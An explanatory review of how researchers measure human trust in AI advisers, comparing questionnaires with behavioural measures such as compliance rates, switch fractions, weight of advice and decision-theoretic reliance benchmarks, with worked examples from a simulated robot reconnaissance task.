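# Do behavioural measures of trust in AI predict better than self-report, and how do explanations change compliance with AI advice?

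## Trust, compliance and the experiments that measure them

Trust in artificial intelligence (AI) is the attitude people hold towards an AI system when they expect it to help them, cannot be sure that it will, and stand to lose something if it doesn't. Psychologists, engineers and computer scientists study it because many decisions now start with a machine's recommendation, which somebody then has to accept or reject. Some researchers measure trust with questionnaires or ratings, while others count how often people follow the advice. The two measures often give different results. This makes it harder to improve how people use AI advice, because a change such as adding an explanation may improve their opinion of a system without changing their decisions.

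Research on trust in AI grew out of earlier work on autopilots and factory controllers. Pilots who trusted an autopilot failed to take manual control even as it crashed their Airbus A320. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, contrasts these accidents with the opposite failure, in which operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers and lost much of their potential benefit.

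### Attitude and behaviour

*Trust Us* (Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen, 2024) reports that Lee and See's definition of trust is one of the two that AI researchers cite most. Lee and See define trust as an attitude, the expectation that a human or machine will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. If a system were certain to help and the person had nothing to lose, the question of trust would not arise.

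Calling trust an attitude places it in a sequence that Lee and See took from the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein. Beliefs feed an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. For example, a driver who believes her navigation system found good routes last week regards it favourably, intends to follow it this morning, and takes the exit it recommends. But she may not follow it if she is too busy to look at the screen, is more confident in her own knowledge of the roads, or finds that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Wisniewski and colleagues use a similar example of a driver who says, perhaps sincerely, that she trusts the system's rush-hour routes but then stays on her usual road.

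The other much-cited definition comes from research on workplaces. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions. This makes trust an intention, which is one step closer to behaviour than an attitude. Wisniewski and colleagues combine the two definitions by proposing that people weigh their attitude towards the system against the risk they see in the situation, and then are either willing to depend on it or not. Mayer and colleagues also distinguish willingness from behaviour. An employee may cooperate with a colleague he distrusts, and so appear to trust him, because a powerful manager would punish the colleague for any betrayal.

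Compliance and reliance both refer to behaviour. Compliance means choosing what the AI recommended in a given decision. It is one form of reliance, which covers any decision or action that a person bases on the AI, such as leaving an autopilot switched on. A narrower usage in the human-factors literature, which studies how people operate machines, goes back to *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001). Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012) explain in *On the relation between reliance and compliance in an aided visual scanning* that, in this usage, compliance means acting when an alarm sounds and reliance means not acting while it is silent.

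### Who is trusting, and what they judge

Some people trust more readily than others before they know anything about the other party. Mayer and colleagues treat this disposition to trust as a stable trait, and expect it to matter most when no other information is available. State trust is trust in a particular system at a particular time, and it changes with experience. Hoff and Bashir (2015) reviewed 127 studies and sorted the findings similarly, into trust that people bring with them, trust that depends on the situation, and trust that they learn.

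A person's disposition to trust appeals to designers because a questionnaire can measure it in advance. Gurney, Pynadath and Wang (2023) set out the hypothesis in *Comparing Psychometric and Behavioral Predictors of Compliance During Human-AI Interactions*. Someone with a trusting disposition takes a chance on the system's first recommendations. If the system is reliable, the good results increase trust, which leads to more compliance. A wary person never enters that loop, and might need a fuller explanation to get started. The hypothesis is plausible but needs testing, and some older results don't fit it well. Lee and See report an experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of the automation's failures in one condition, against 18.7% for low scorers. If trusting people also watch more closely, or adjust faster, a high score need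 not mean more compliance with bad advice.

What do people judge when they decide how far to trust someone? Mayer and colleagues boiled a long list of candidates down to three traits:

- Ability is the set of skills that lets a party get results in some domain. A brilliant analyst may be hopeless with customers, so trust in ability does not carry over from one task to another.
- Benevolence is the wish to do the trusting person good, apart from any selfish profit motive.
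- Integrity is adherence to principles that the trusting person finds acceptable.

In their example, a well-meaning mentor who does not know the company can damage a junior employee's career, and an able, honest mentor with no attachment to the employee may disclose a mistake the employee confided because doing so benefits the company.

This scheme fits machines imperfectly. Lee and See match ability to a machine's performance (what it does and how reliably), integrity to its process (whether its algorithms suit the situation), and benevolence to its purpose (why its designers built it). The benevolence match is the weakest because automation has no intentions of its own and can only reflect those of its designers, although people do attribute motives to machines that talk. It is therefore not obvious what a questionnaire item about a robot's benevolence measures.

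### Trust that fits the system

Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Trust that exceeds the system's capability is overtrust, which leads people to misuse the system, and trust that falls short of it is distrust, which leads them to neglect it. *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare* (Wong, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives medical examples of both. Operators relied too heavily on the software of the Therac-25, a medical device whose failures caused severe harm. Clinicians who receive many poorly targeted medication warnings learn to override them, including some they should heed.

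The test is simpler for a single piece of advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 studies, describes overreliance as accepting incorrect advice and underreliance as rejecting correct advice. It uses the term appropriate reliance for following correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice. Calibrated trust can help people avoid both errors, but it does not guarantee that they will.

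A compliance rate alone cannot show whether people follow an AI's advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Suppose an AI gives ten yes-or-no recommendations, eight of them right. Anna follows the eight right ones and rejects the two wrong ones. Ben follows both wrong ones and six of the right ones. Both comply 80% of the time, but Anna makes ten correct decisions and Ben makes six. Carla follows every recommendation, so she complies 100% of the time and makes eight correct decisions. She might also accurately tell a researcher that the system is right about 80% of the time. Her trust would then match the system's overall record, but it wouldn't help her spot the two errors.

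Accurate trust can also lead to poor decisions when people misjudge the risk. Wisniewski and colleagues point out that a driver may judge her navigation system correctly and still follow it when she shouldn't, because she underestimates her chances of doing well on her usual road.

### The reconnaissance task

Many of the experiments on these questions use the same simulated mission, developed at the University of Southern California. *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team* (Wang, Pynadath and Hill) describes the 2016 version. A participant at a computer searches a foreign town with a robot, in three missions of eight buildings each. The robot enters each building first, with a camera that can detect gunmen, a microphone that picks up conversations, and a sensor for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It then labels the building safe or dangerous, and the participant chooses whether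 to put on protective gear before entering.

Protective gear takes about 30 seconds to put on and another 30 to take off. A participant who enters a dangerous building without it dies in the simulation, and the team has to search the whole town again from the start. If a death wastes *D* minutes and the probability of danger is *p*, entering without gear wastes *p* × *D* minutes on average, while using the gear takes one minute. If *D* were ten minutes, for example, wearing the gear would save time on average whenever the chance of danger was above 10%. So a participant who learns that the robot reports "safe" with only 67% confidence has good reason to wear the gear anyway.

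The robot's recommendations come from a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard method of planning when the true state of the world is hidden. It estimates the probability that a building contains a threat and updates that estimate with the sensor readings. It then calculates the injury and delay each possible recommendation would probably cause, and the robot issues the one that scores best. Wang and colleagues varied the robot's ability by changing its sensors. One version was always right, while the other had a faulty camera that missed gunmen, so it occasionally labelled a dangerous building safe. Participants found out which labels were wrong by entering the buildings.

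They also varied what the robot communicated. Some participants saw only its verdict, such as "I think the place is safe." Others also saw its level of confidence, for instance 78%, or what each sensor had detected. Researchers use "explanation" to mean this kind of information about a recommendation's grounds, its certainty or how the system reached it.

The task yields both kinds of measurement from the same people. After each mission participants rated the robot's ability, benevolence and integrity on items adapted from a questionnaire about trust between people, with scores from 1 to 7. Wang and colleagues analysed only the ability ratings, since their explanations were about the robot's ability. Compliance came from the computer's log:

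compliance = 100 × (decisions that matched the robot's recommendation) ÷ (all decisions)

Leaving the gear off after a "safe" counts as compliance just as much as putting it on after a "dangerous", so a cautious person who wears it in every building will survive them all but get a mediocre compliance score.

Gurney and colleagues later drew on three experiments with this set-up. In one, online workers searched 24 buildings. In another, West Point cadets completed eight missions of 15 buildings, each with a different robot. In the most recent, online workers searched 45 buildings in one long mission, with a robot that learned its decision rule through reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards). None of these robots was a language model, and the only penalty for a death was lost time. However, the task gives researchers control, because they know whether each recommendation was right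 and can compare it with the participant's decision.

### Why the findings on transparency conflict

Much of the interest in explanations rests on the hope that people will trust a system more if they can see how it works, and use it more if they trust it. Experiments have not consistently supported this. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2022) suggest in *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (explainable AI) that this is partly a measurement problem, because researchers have used "trust" to mean both an attitude and a behaviour.

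Two studies from 2019 measured trust differently and got different results when they tested whether explanations increase it. Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan had people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive, with help from a machine's predictions. Highlighted text and example-based explanations raised trust, which Lai and Tan defined as the percentage of cases in which people followed the machine's prediction. Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues showed people different interfaces to an algorithm for university admissions. Revealing the algorithm's inner workings improved people's understanding of it but did not change their trust, as measured on a survey scale. These findings are compatible if Lai and Tan measured reliance and Cheng and colleagues measured an attitude.

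Scharowski and colleagues offer these two examples only as illustrations in a position paper, and they can't show how much of the disagreement in the field comes from this mix-up. The studies also differed in task and type of explanation, and either difference could account for the contrast. Experiments that take both measures from the same people are better evidence. In the 2016 reconnaissance experiment, explanations raised participants' ratings of the robot's ability but had no significant overall effect on compliance. Scharowski and colleagues also cite a 2003 study by Mary Dzindolet and colleagues, in which people rated some automated aids as more trustworthy than others but were equally likely to rely on all of them.

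Researchers who use only questionnaires may wrongly conclude that people will use a system, and researchers who only log behaviour may credit people with trust they don't have. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) still describes the evidence on trust as mixed and self-report as the usual way of measuring it. The study examined explanations of what would have had to be different for the system to give another answer, and it measured reliance instead of self-reported trust.

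The first question is whether people's self-reported trust or their past behaviour better predicts whether they will later follow an AI's advice. The second is whether adding an explanation to the advice changes how people rate the system, how often they comply, or how often they are right.

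## How questionnaires measure trust, and what distorts the answers

Most researchers who study trust in AI measure it by asking people. Abramson, Sora-Cardenas and colleagues (2026), in *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, reviewed 33 studies published between January 2023 and June 2025, and in 24 of them self-report was the only measure of trust. Seven combined self-report with another measure, usually behaviour, and two used behaviour alone. The reviewers may have somewhat overstated how much more common questionnaires are, because they searched for phrases such as "trust scale" and "trust questionnaire", which are more likely to appear in papers that use one.

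No instrument appeared in more than seven of the 33 studies, fifteen sources of questionnaire items appeared only once, and 12 papers did not define trust at all. Earlier research on automation was no more consistent. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (2021), a review of the available measures, found that the most common method was a scale that researchers had made themselves, often with a single question.

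### From statements to a score

A trust questionnaire is usually a list of statements, and people mark how far they agree with each one, for instance from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The questionnaire used with the reconnaissance robot was adapted from an employee survey that Roger Mayer and James Davis published in 1999 to measure trust in top management. *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words* (Gurney, Pynadath and Wang, 2023) gives the adapted version, in which a statement about whether top management is capable of performing its job became one about whether the robot is capable of performing its tasks. It has 13 statements about ability, five about benevolence and three about integrity, and each trait gets its own score.

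Suppose a participant called Dana rates the robot's benevolence after a mission. She gives 3 for its concern for her welfare, 2 for whether her needs matter to it, 6 for the statement that it would not knowingly hurt her, 4 for looking out for what is important to her, and 5 for understanding her goals. Her benevolence score is the mean of these five ratings, which is 4.

Scoring integrity takes one more step because one of its three statements is negative: "The robot's actions and behaviors are not very consistent." Dana disagrees and marks 2. Disagreeing with this statement favours the robot, so the researcher reverse-codes the item by subtracting her answer from 8, which gives 6. Dana also marks 4 for liking the robot's values and 5 for the sound principles that seem to guide it. Her integrity score is (6 + 4 + 5) ÷ 3 = 5. Without the reversal it would have been 3.7. Negative items also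 reduce the effect of agreeing with everything, since someone who marks 7 three times scores 5 instead of 7.

Dana's 4 for the robot's values may mean that she was lukewarm about them, or that she thinks a robot has no values and chose the middle of the scale to get past the question. One newer questionnaire, the Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust, deals with this by letting people mark a statement as not applicable.

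Averaging loses information too. Two of the 13 ability statements are about the camera, which was the faulty part in the less able version of the robot. A participant who noticed the fault might give those two statements a 1 and the rest a 7. Her average ability rating would be 6.1, which looks like nearly complete confidence, although she knows when to doubt the robot.

Researchers average the answers on the assumption that the statements all measure the same thing. The usual check is Cronbach's alpha, which measures internal consistency, or how far people who score high on one item also score high on the others. For *k* items:

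α = *k* ÷ (*k* − 1) × (1 − sum of the items' variances ÷ variance of the total score)

Variance is the spread of the answers across people. If the items are uncorrelated, the variance of the total is the sum of the items' variances, and alpha is 0. If each person gives the same answer to every item, but answers differ between people, alpha is 1. Between these extremes, alpha rises with the number of items as well as with how strongly they correlate. Six items of equal variance that all correlate at 0.5 give an alpha of 0.86, while three such items give 0.75.

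Gurney and colleagues cut the scale for rating the robot's integrity from six items to three because statements about justice, fairness and sharing plans made no sense for the robot. They acknowledge that a scale this short gives noisier results. They also say that moving a questionnaire from managers to robots undermines its original validation, so it needs to be validated again.

A high alpha can show that a questionnaire's items are related, but not that they measure trust. Three statements about a robot's paintwork could also reach 0.95. Whether the items measure trust is a question of validity, which requires evidence from outside the questionnaire.

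### What the main questionnaires cover

Some questionnaires measure a person's disposition to trust, and others measure state trust, the person's current trust in one system. The two are easy to confuse when both are scored from 1 to 7.

| Questionnaire | Subject of the statements | Kind of trust | Usual timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disposition to Trust Inventory (DTI) | People in general | Disposition | Before use |
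| Propensity to Trust in Technology, adapted | Technology in general | Disposition | Before use |
| Jian checklist | One particular system | State trust | After a block of trials, or at the end |
| Mayer and Davis scale, adapted | One robot's ability, benevolence and integrity | State trust | After a mission |

The DTI has 12 items, none of which mentions a machine. Three are about other people's benevolence, three about their integrity, three about the competence of professionals, and three about the respondent's own habit of trusting new acquaintances. A typical item is "In general, most folks keep their promises."

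McKnight, Choudhury and Kacmar (2002), in *Developing and Validating Trust Measures for e-Commerce*, built the inventory as one part of a larger model of trust in online shopping. They were interested in whether people would share personal information, buy something or act on a website's advice. Observing these behaviours would have cost too much, as Gurney and colleagues point out in their comparison of predictors, so McKnight and colleagues asked participants how likely they would be to do such things. They cited earlier research in which stated intentions came close to actual behaviour.

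The DTI's developers checked one set of answers against another set from the same people. This evidence is fairly weak, because someone who likes to appear trusting can do so in both sets, and it concerns shoppers rather than people working with AI. By 2023 the article had more than 6,000 citations, including many from research on AI, yet Gurney and colleagues found no publication that validated the inventory for people working with AI. In their own data, the inventory did not predict compliance as its users had hoped.

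Some questionnaires measure trust in technology in general, which is closer to trust in AI. Rieger, Roesler and Manzey (2022) used a three-item scale of this kind in *Challenging presumed technological superiority when working with (artificial) colleagues*. One item closely matches the DTI's "I usually trust people until they give me a reason not to", with "information technology" in place of "people". In 2019, Sarah Jessup and colleagues published work on measuring the propensity to trust automation, a narrower category than technology. Gurney and colleagues note that such measures were not designed specifically for AI and that few researchers have adopted them.

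A questionnaire given after people have used a system may measure their reaction to it as well as their disposition. Rieger and colleagues gave their technology scale at the end of the experiment, when half the participants had already seen their adviser make an obvious mistake. The groups' average scores did not differ significantly, which is reassuring, but a disposition is best measured before people use the system.

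Unlike the other questionnaires, the Jian checklist began with what people mean by trust instead of with a theory. For *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*, Jian, Bisantz and colleagues (1998) collected 138 words from older questionnaires, dictionaries and thesauri. Seven graduate students in linguistics or English picked out the words related to trust and added more of their own, producing a list of 96. Another 120 people then rated how closely each word was related to trust or to distrust.

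Words that scored high for trust scored low for distrust, with a correlation of about −0.95, so Jian and colleagues treated the two as opposite ends of one scale. Finally, participants judged how similar pairs of words were. The researchers used cluster analysis to group the words by similarity, and based 12 statements about a system on these groups. Some statements are negative, such as whether the system is deceptive, and need to be reverse-coded to get a single score.

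This is careful work on vocabulary, but it does not test the finished questionnaire. The expert reviewers of George Mason University's HRI Scale Database (2025), a catalogue of scales for human-robot interaction research, found no report of a validity test. They add that participants judged single words, whereas the checklist consists of sentences, and that it is unclear whether anyone tested the sentences.

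*Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'* (Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues, 2019) later found that the checklist is skewed towards positive ratings. An average above the midpoint is therefore poor evidence that people trust a system. Comparing two groups is safer, as long as the skew is similar in both.

A single question may be enough to measure trust. Rieger and colleagues had asked people to rate their trust in their adviser from 0 to 100, and a reviewer doubted that this was good enough. So they repeated part of one experiment with both the single question and the 12-item Jian checklist, and varied which came first. Both measures showed the same differences between groups, and they correlated at 0.84, which means they shared about 70% of their variation.

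That result shows that the single question can stand in for the 12-item checklist, at least for comparing groups in that task. Both measures could share the same faults, though, and neither was tested as a predictor of anything. The single question is more practical because researchers can repeat it many times during a task, while the checklist usually has to wait for a break.

### The same adviser, different ratings

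People who see the same system do the same things can give it different trust ratings, on average, just because it was labelled differently. In Rieger and colleagues' three online experiments, 823 people assessed loan applications, simulated X-rays or chemical containers with help from an adviser described as an AI, a conventional decision support system or an experienced colleague. Whatever the description, the adviser gave either ten correct recommendations or nine correct ones and one blatant error.

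People trusted the "colleague" more in all three experiments. For loans, the average rating was 85 out of 100 for the colleague and 76 for the AI. Yet the label did not significantly affect how far people's loan decisions departed from the advice, or how reliable they thought the advice was.

Asking people to estimate an adviser's reliability is useful because their answers can be checked against its record. In the X-ray task, participants put the adviser's reliability at 77% on average, although it had been right 90% or 100% of the time. The samples may also have lost some very trusting people, because the researchers excluded 77 participants who copied the blatantly wrong recommendation exactly. The researchers couldn't tell whether these participants had trusted the adviser too much or hadn't been paying attention.

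People's own results may colour their ratings as well. Gurney and colleagues looked for this in two of the reconnaissance experiments, the 2016 one and the later one with the learning robot. A script fixed the sensor readings and the sequence of right and wrong recommendations, so participants who worked with the same version of the robot got different results only because they made different choices. The researchers then fitted a regression, an equation that estimates how much each factor contributes to a rating while allowing for the others:

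rating = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × (share of choices that were correct) + *b*₂ × (share of recommendations followed) + effect of the robot's version

Gurney and colleagues argue that the coefficient *b*₁ should be zero if people judged the robot only by its behaviour. In the 2016 experiment it was 3.0 for benevolence and 1.9 for integrity, both statistically significant, with 199 participants. For ability it was 0.1, which is indistinguishable from zero, but only 78 people had answered all the ability items, too few for a fair test.

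The later experiment, which had 159 participants, repeated the earlier result only for benevolence, with a coefficient of 4.5. The coefficient for ability was 3.0, but adding the two shares did not significantly improve the equation's fit. There was no significant effect for integrity.

The coefficient of 3.0 looks large on a seven-point scale because it is the predicted gap in benevolence ratings between someone who gets all 24 choices wrong and someone who gets all 24 right. Real participants were much closer together. Gurney and colleagues calculate that each additional correct choice went with a benevolence rating about 0.13 points higher.

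Suppose Dana and Emil had the same faulty robot and each followed 20 of its 24 recommendations, but Emil followed one more wrong recommendation and one fewer right one. He therefore made two fewer correct choices than Dana, and the equation predicts that he will rate the robot's benevolence 2 × 3.0 ÷ 24 = 0.25 points lower. Among people who complied equally often, the coefficient thus reflects how much of the advice they followed was wrong. Participants with the perfect robot cannot help separate the share of recommendations followed from the share of correct choices, because they chose correctly exactly when they followed the robot.

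This makes the finding harder to interpret. Gurney and colleagues think that people used irrelevant information. Perhaps their mood after a good or bad mission affected their ratings, or they found it more comfortable to blame the robot than themselves. But if Emil walked unprotected into a building full of gunmen because the robot had called it safe, its advice hurt him in a way that it did not hurt Dana. It isn't obviously a mistake for him to give the robot a lower rating for concern for his welfare. Either way, the rating reflects Emil's experience as well as the robot's behaviour, so it is a poor guide to the robot alone.

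Caution is also warranted because the researchers had collected the data for another purpose and had not measured anyone's mood. In the 2016 experiment they averaged ratings taken after each of the three missions, so some ratings came before some of the choices meant to explain them. Disliking the robot early on might have changed a person's later choices. The effect is also modest. In the later experiment, adding the two shares to the equation raised the proportion of variation in benevolence ratings it explained from 2.5% to 11.4%. Gurney and colleagues suggest a better test, in which everyone gets similar results and the experimenters change people's moods.

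### When people answer

A trust rating also depends on what has just happened. *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists' Trust in Automated Pill Recognition* (2026) reports an experiment in which pharmacists checked whether a prescription contained the right drug. Sometimes the AI rejected a correctly filled prescription. This error reduced reported trust in the AI more when its verdict appeared after the pharmacist had already decided than when it was visible from the start.

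Trust ratings also depend on which cases participants see. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (2026), a pilot study mostly of nurses, trust declined over one series of cases and stayed fairly stable over another. The ratings still carried information, because participants gave wrong recommendations clearly lower trust ratings than right ones, even before anyone told them which were wrong.

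Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, tracked trust ratings through a longer decline and recovery in the accuracy of advice. At Paderborn University and online, 131 people classified images, first alone and then, in a second session, with advice. Some sorted abstract shapes into two types, and others judged whether pictures were real or AI-generated. The "AI" was a script whose advice had a 90% chance of being right for three blocks of 24 images, then 75%, 60% and 45% for one block each, and then 90% again for the last three. Participants rated five times how much they trusted, distrusted and used the advice, with one question for each.

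Half of the participants had been told to stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI. The instruction made no clear difference to their overall trust ratings, and they accepted about 77% of the advice, compared with 78% in the other group. If anything, the group told to be cautious gained slightly less from correct advice.

According to Peters and Scharlau, trust barely changed when accuracy first fell to 75%, but by the end of the bad phase it had fallen and distrust had risen. Neither recovered when the advice improved. The direction of the change is uncertain, though, because the paper contradicts itself. The abstract reports that trust rose and distrust fell, and the signs of the published regression coefficients seem to agree. The results section, discussion and conclusion all describe a loss of trust, as does Peters in Paderborn University's press release *AI study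 shows*. The data are public, so checking them could settle the matter.

The lack of recovery does not depend on the answer. Trust ratings shifted during the bad phase and stayed there, but performance recovered. On a measure of how well people told the two categories apart, where 0 is guessing, it fell from 2.0 to about 1.3 and then returned to 2.0. People's ratings of how much they used the advice also returned to their starting level, although people gave these ratings at the same moments as the trust ratings.

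## How behaviour is turned into a measure of trust, and how the task changes the result

A log of people's decisions does not depend on how a question is worded or on their mood when they answer it, but researchers turn the log into a number in different ways. Some count every decision that matches the AI's advice. Others count only the decisions in which people changed their minds, or score responses to right and wrong advice separately. The choice of measure can change which of two people scores higher on trust, even though the log is the same.

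### Ten decisions, five measures

Suppose Fiona and Goran look at the same ten buildings from the street, and each writes down how likely each building is to be dangerous. A robot then gives an estimate of 70% for every building, and they may revise theirs. An estimate above 50% counts as "dangerous" and one below 50% as "safe". Only buildings 1 to 7 are dangerous, so the robot's advice is right for those seven and wrong for buildings 8 to 10.

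| Building | Truth | Fiona, first → final | Goran, first → final |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dangerous | 60 → 65 | 90 → 90 |
| 2 | Dangerous | 60 → 65 | 90 → 90 |
| 3 | Dangerous | 60 → 65 | 90 → 90 |
| 4 | Dangerous | 60 → 65 | 45 → 55 |
| 5 | Dangerous | 60 → 65 | 45 → 55 |
| 6 | Dangerous | 40 → 55 | 45 → 55 |
| 7 | Dangerous | 10 → 40 | 20 → 20 |
| 8 | Safe | 60 → 65 | 45 → 55 |
| 9 | Safe | 60 → 65 | 20 → 20 |
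| 10 | Safe | 10 → 40 | 20 → 20 |

The simplest measure is the agreement rate. Compliance in the reconnaissance task is a measure of this kind:

agreement rate = final answers that match the advice ÷ all decisions

Fiona ends up answering "dangerous", as the robot did, for eight of the ten buildings and Goran for seven, so their agreement rates are 80% and 70%. But Fiona had already answered "dangerous" for seven of her eight buildings before she heard from the robot. *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) tabulates the common formulas with the limits of each, and its main criticism of agreement rates is that they count answers people had already given before they received the advice.

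The switch fraction leaves out the cases in which the person and the AI agreed from the start:

switch fraction = switches to the AI's answer ÷ initial disagreements

Fiona disagreed with the robot three times and switched once, or 33%. Goran disagreed seven times and switched four times, or 57%, so he now looks more trusting than Fiona. Another advantage of a switch fraction is that nobody needs to know the right answer to calculate it. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), for example, a chatbot argued that a budget recommended by experts was too high. The researchers counted a change from approving the budget to rejecting it as following the advice, whether or not the budget was a good one.

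When people give numerical estimates, researchers can also measure how far they move:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

A value of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. Fiona always moves halfway to the robot's figure, so her average is 0.5. Goran moves from 45 to 55 on four occasions, which is 0.4 of the distance to 70, and otherwise doesn't move. His average is 0.16. Fiona's change for building 7, from 10 to 40, is larger than any of Goran's, but the switch fraction doesn't count it because she stays below 50.

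*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that, of the usual measures, only weight of advice extends to numerical estimates. With yes-or-no answers, it can only be 0 or 1 for each disagreement, so its average equals the switch fraction. The score also depends on the formula used. Campagner and colleagues' version ignores the direction of movement, so someone who moved from 60 to 55 after hearing "70" would score 0.5, the same as someone who moved to 65.

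None of these measures takes account of whether the advice was right. Max Schemmer and colleagues proposed a pair that does:

relative AI reliance = switches to right advice ÷ cases where the first answer was wrong and the advice right

relative self-reliance = right first answers kept ÷ cases where the first answer was right and the advice wrong

Fiona was initially wrong about buildings 6 and 7 and accepted the robot's correction on one of them, so her relative AI reliance is 50%. Goran accepted three corrections out of four, so his is 75%. The robot contradicted one of Fiona's right answers, and she kept it. It contradicted three of Goran's, and he kept two.

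| Measure | Fiona | Goran |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 80% | 70% |
| Switch fraction | 33% | 57% |
| Weight of advice | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| Relative AI reliance | 50% | 75% |
| Relative self-reliance | 100% | 67% |
| Right first answers | 6 | 6 |
| Right final answers | 7 | 8 |

Fiona's relative self-reliance score of 100% means she never overrelied on the robot by that measure, but it is based on a single building. The score leaves out buildings 8 and 9, where she gave the robot's wrong answer, because she was already wrong about them before the robot answered. The usual definition of overreliance includes those buildings, so by that definition she overrelied in two of the three cases where the robot was wrong, and Goran in only one. Raees and Papangelis found both measures in regular use. Of the 22 studies they reviewed, 13 reported overreliance, ten relative AI reliance and nine relative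 self-reliance.

### Why following advice may not show trust

Agreement can be a coincidence. If two people each get 70% of a set of yes-or-no questions right and their mistakes are unrelated, they will give the same answer to 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the questions. An agreement rate of 60% with an AI may therefore reflect almost no influence.

Campagner and colleagues saw the same problem among professionals when they analysed four studies of medical diagnosis, in which 330 practitioners made more than 15,000 decisions. Final decisions matched the AI's advice in up to 81% of cases, but this agreement was a poor measure of whether the advice had helped. In the study of MRI scans, when a practitioner's first answer was wrong and the AI's advice was right, the odds of keeping the wrong answer were about seven times the odds of accepting the correction.

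If a study didn't record people's answers before they saw the AI's advice, researchers can estimate the advice's influence by comparing those people with a control group that got no advice. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) does this for some older experiments. Suppose 40% of unaided people disagree with the AI about a case, but only 10% of those who see its advice do. The advice has then reduced disagreement by 30 of a possible 40 percentage points, an acceptance rate of 75%. This works only for groups, since nobody knows what any one advised person would have answered alone.

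Even a switch is ambiguous, because people who are unsure may change their answer for almost any reason. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) allow for this in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* by estimating how often people would switch by chance. The estimate is (1 − *c*) ÷ 2, where *c* is a person's confidence in their first answer, from 0 to 1. Someone with no confidence would switch half the time, and someone who is certain would never switch. For the questions that participants in one of their experiments felt least sure about, chance switching came to 40%, so a switch fraction of 40% there would not have been evidence of trust.

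People may also follow advice because checking it takes more time than it saves. Suppose an AI is wrong one time in ten, a mistake takes ten minutes to fix, and checking a recommendation takes two. Checking saves only one minute on average, so a busy person will accept everything, including the errors, even if they know exactly how unreliable the AI is. If a mistake takes an hour to fix, checking saves six minutes on average, and the same person will start checking. Their compliance with wrong advice falls although their opinion of the AI hasn't changed. Raees and Papangelis give a similar contrast from the literature, that people have more reason to question an AI's help with an email to their boss than its assessment of whether a tweet sounds cheerful.

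Raees and Papangelis report that people who lack expertise rely more on an AI as a task gets harder. They may trust the AI no more than an expert does, but have less confidence in their own judgement.

Researchers sometimes record other behaviour, such as how often people delegate a decision to the AI entirely. Delegation is stronger evidence of reliance than agreement, because people can agree with the AI by coincidence, but they may delegate because they are tired rather than because they trust it. Response time has the same weakness. Someone who accepts a recommendation within two seconds has probably not checked it, but the reason could be trust or boredom. Jones and colleagues excluded participants who averaged less than five seconds a question before receiving any advice, because they judged that these participants weren't paying attention. Researchers can also use a single decision,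 such as whether a person followed the AI's first recommendation, to predict later compliance.

### Comparing people with an ideal decision-maker

Goran followed the robot's advice on building 8, and the advice was wrong. Most studies would record this as overreliance, but his decision was reasonable. He had put the chance of danger at 45% for four buildings, including this one, and the robot was right about three of them. Anyone who knew this pattern would have followed the robot in all four cases.

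Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, argue that judging each decision by its outcome leads to contradictions. People with an AI adviser often do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they should follow its advice more. But researchers who look for the source of the lost accuracy mostly find people accepting wrong advice, which suggests the opposite.

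Their alternative is to compare people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and knows how often each combination of signals goes with each outcome. In every case this imaginary person chooses between the human's first answer and the AI's. The method needs two reference points:

- The baseline is the best result from a fixed rule, either always keeping the human's answer or always taking the AI's. Goran's first answers were right six times and the robot's seven times, so his baseline is seven.
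- The benchmark is the best result from choosing case by case. Suppose the ideal decision-maker sees only the two estimates. She follows the robot whenever Goran says 45, which gives three right answers out of four. She keeps Goran's answer whenever he says 20, which gives two out of three. With the three buildings on which both were right from the start, that makes eight.

The gap between Goran's baseline and his benchmark is one building, which is the most that combining his judgement with the robot's can add. He got eight right, so he used the advice perfectly. Fiona's baseline and benchmark are both seven, and she got seven right. Her own estimates contained nothing that could improve on the robot's, so she did as well as they allowed, even though the table above made her look slightly worse at using advice.

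When people fall short of the benchmark, Guo and colleagues split the shortfall into two parts. Both use the best score that an ideal decision-maker could reach while following the AI exactly as often as the person did:

reliance loss = (benchmark − best score at the person's reliance level) ÷ (benchmark − baseline)

discrimination loss = (best score at the person's reliance level − actual score) ÷ (benchmark − baseline)

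The reliance level is the proportion of disagreements in which the person's final answer matches the AI's. Imagine that Hana makes the same first estimates as Goran and also switches to the robot's answer in four of the seven disagreements, but for buildings 4, 7, 9 and 10. She gets six right. Someone who switched four times could have got eight right, so her reliance loss is (8 − 8) ÷ 1 = 0 and her discrimination loss is (8 − 6) ÷ 1 = 2. She followed the robot as often as she should have, but on the wrong buildings. If she had followed it every time, she would have got seven right, with a reliance loss of 1 and no discrimination loss.

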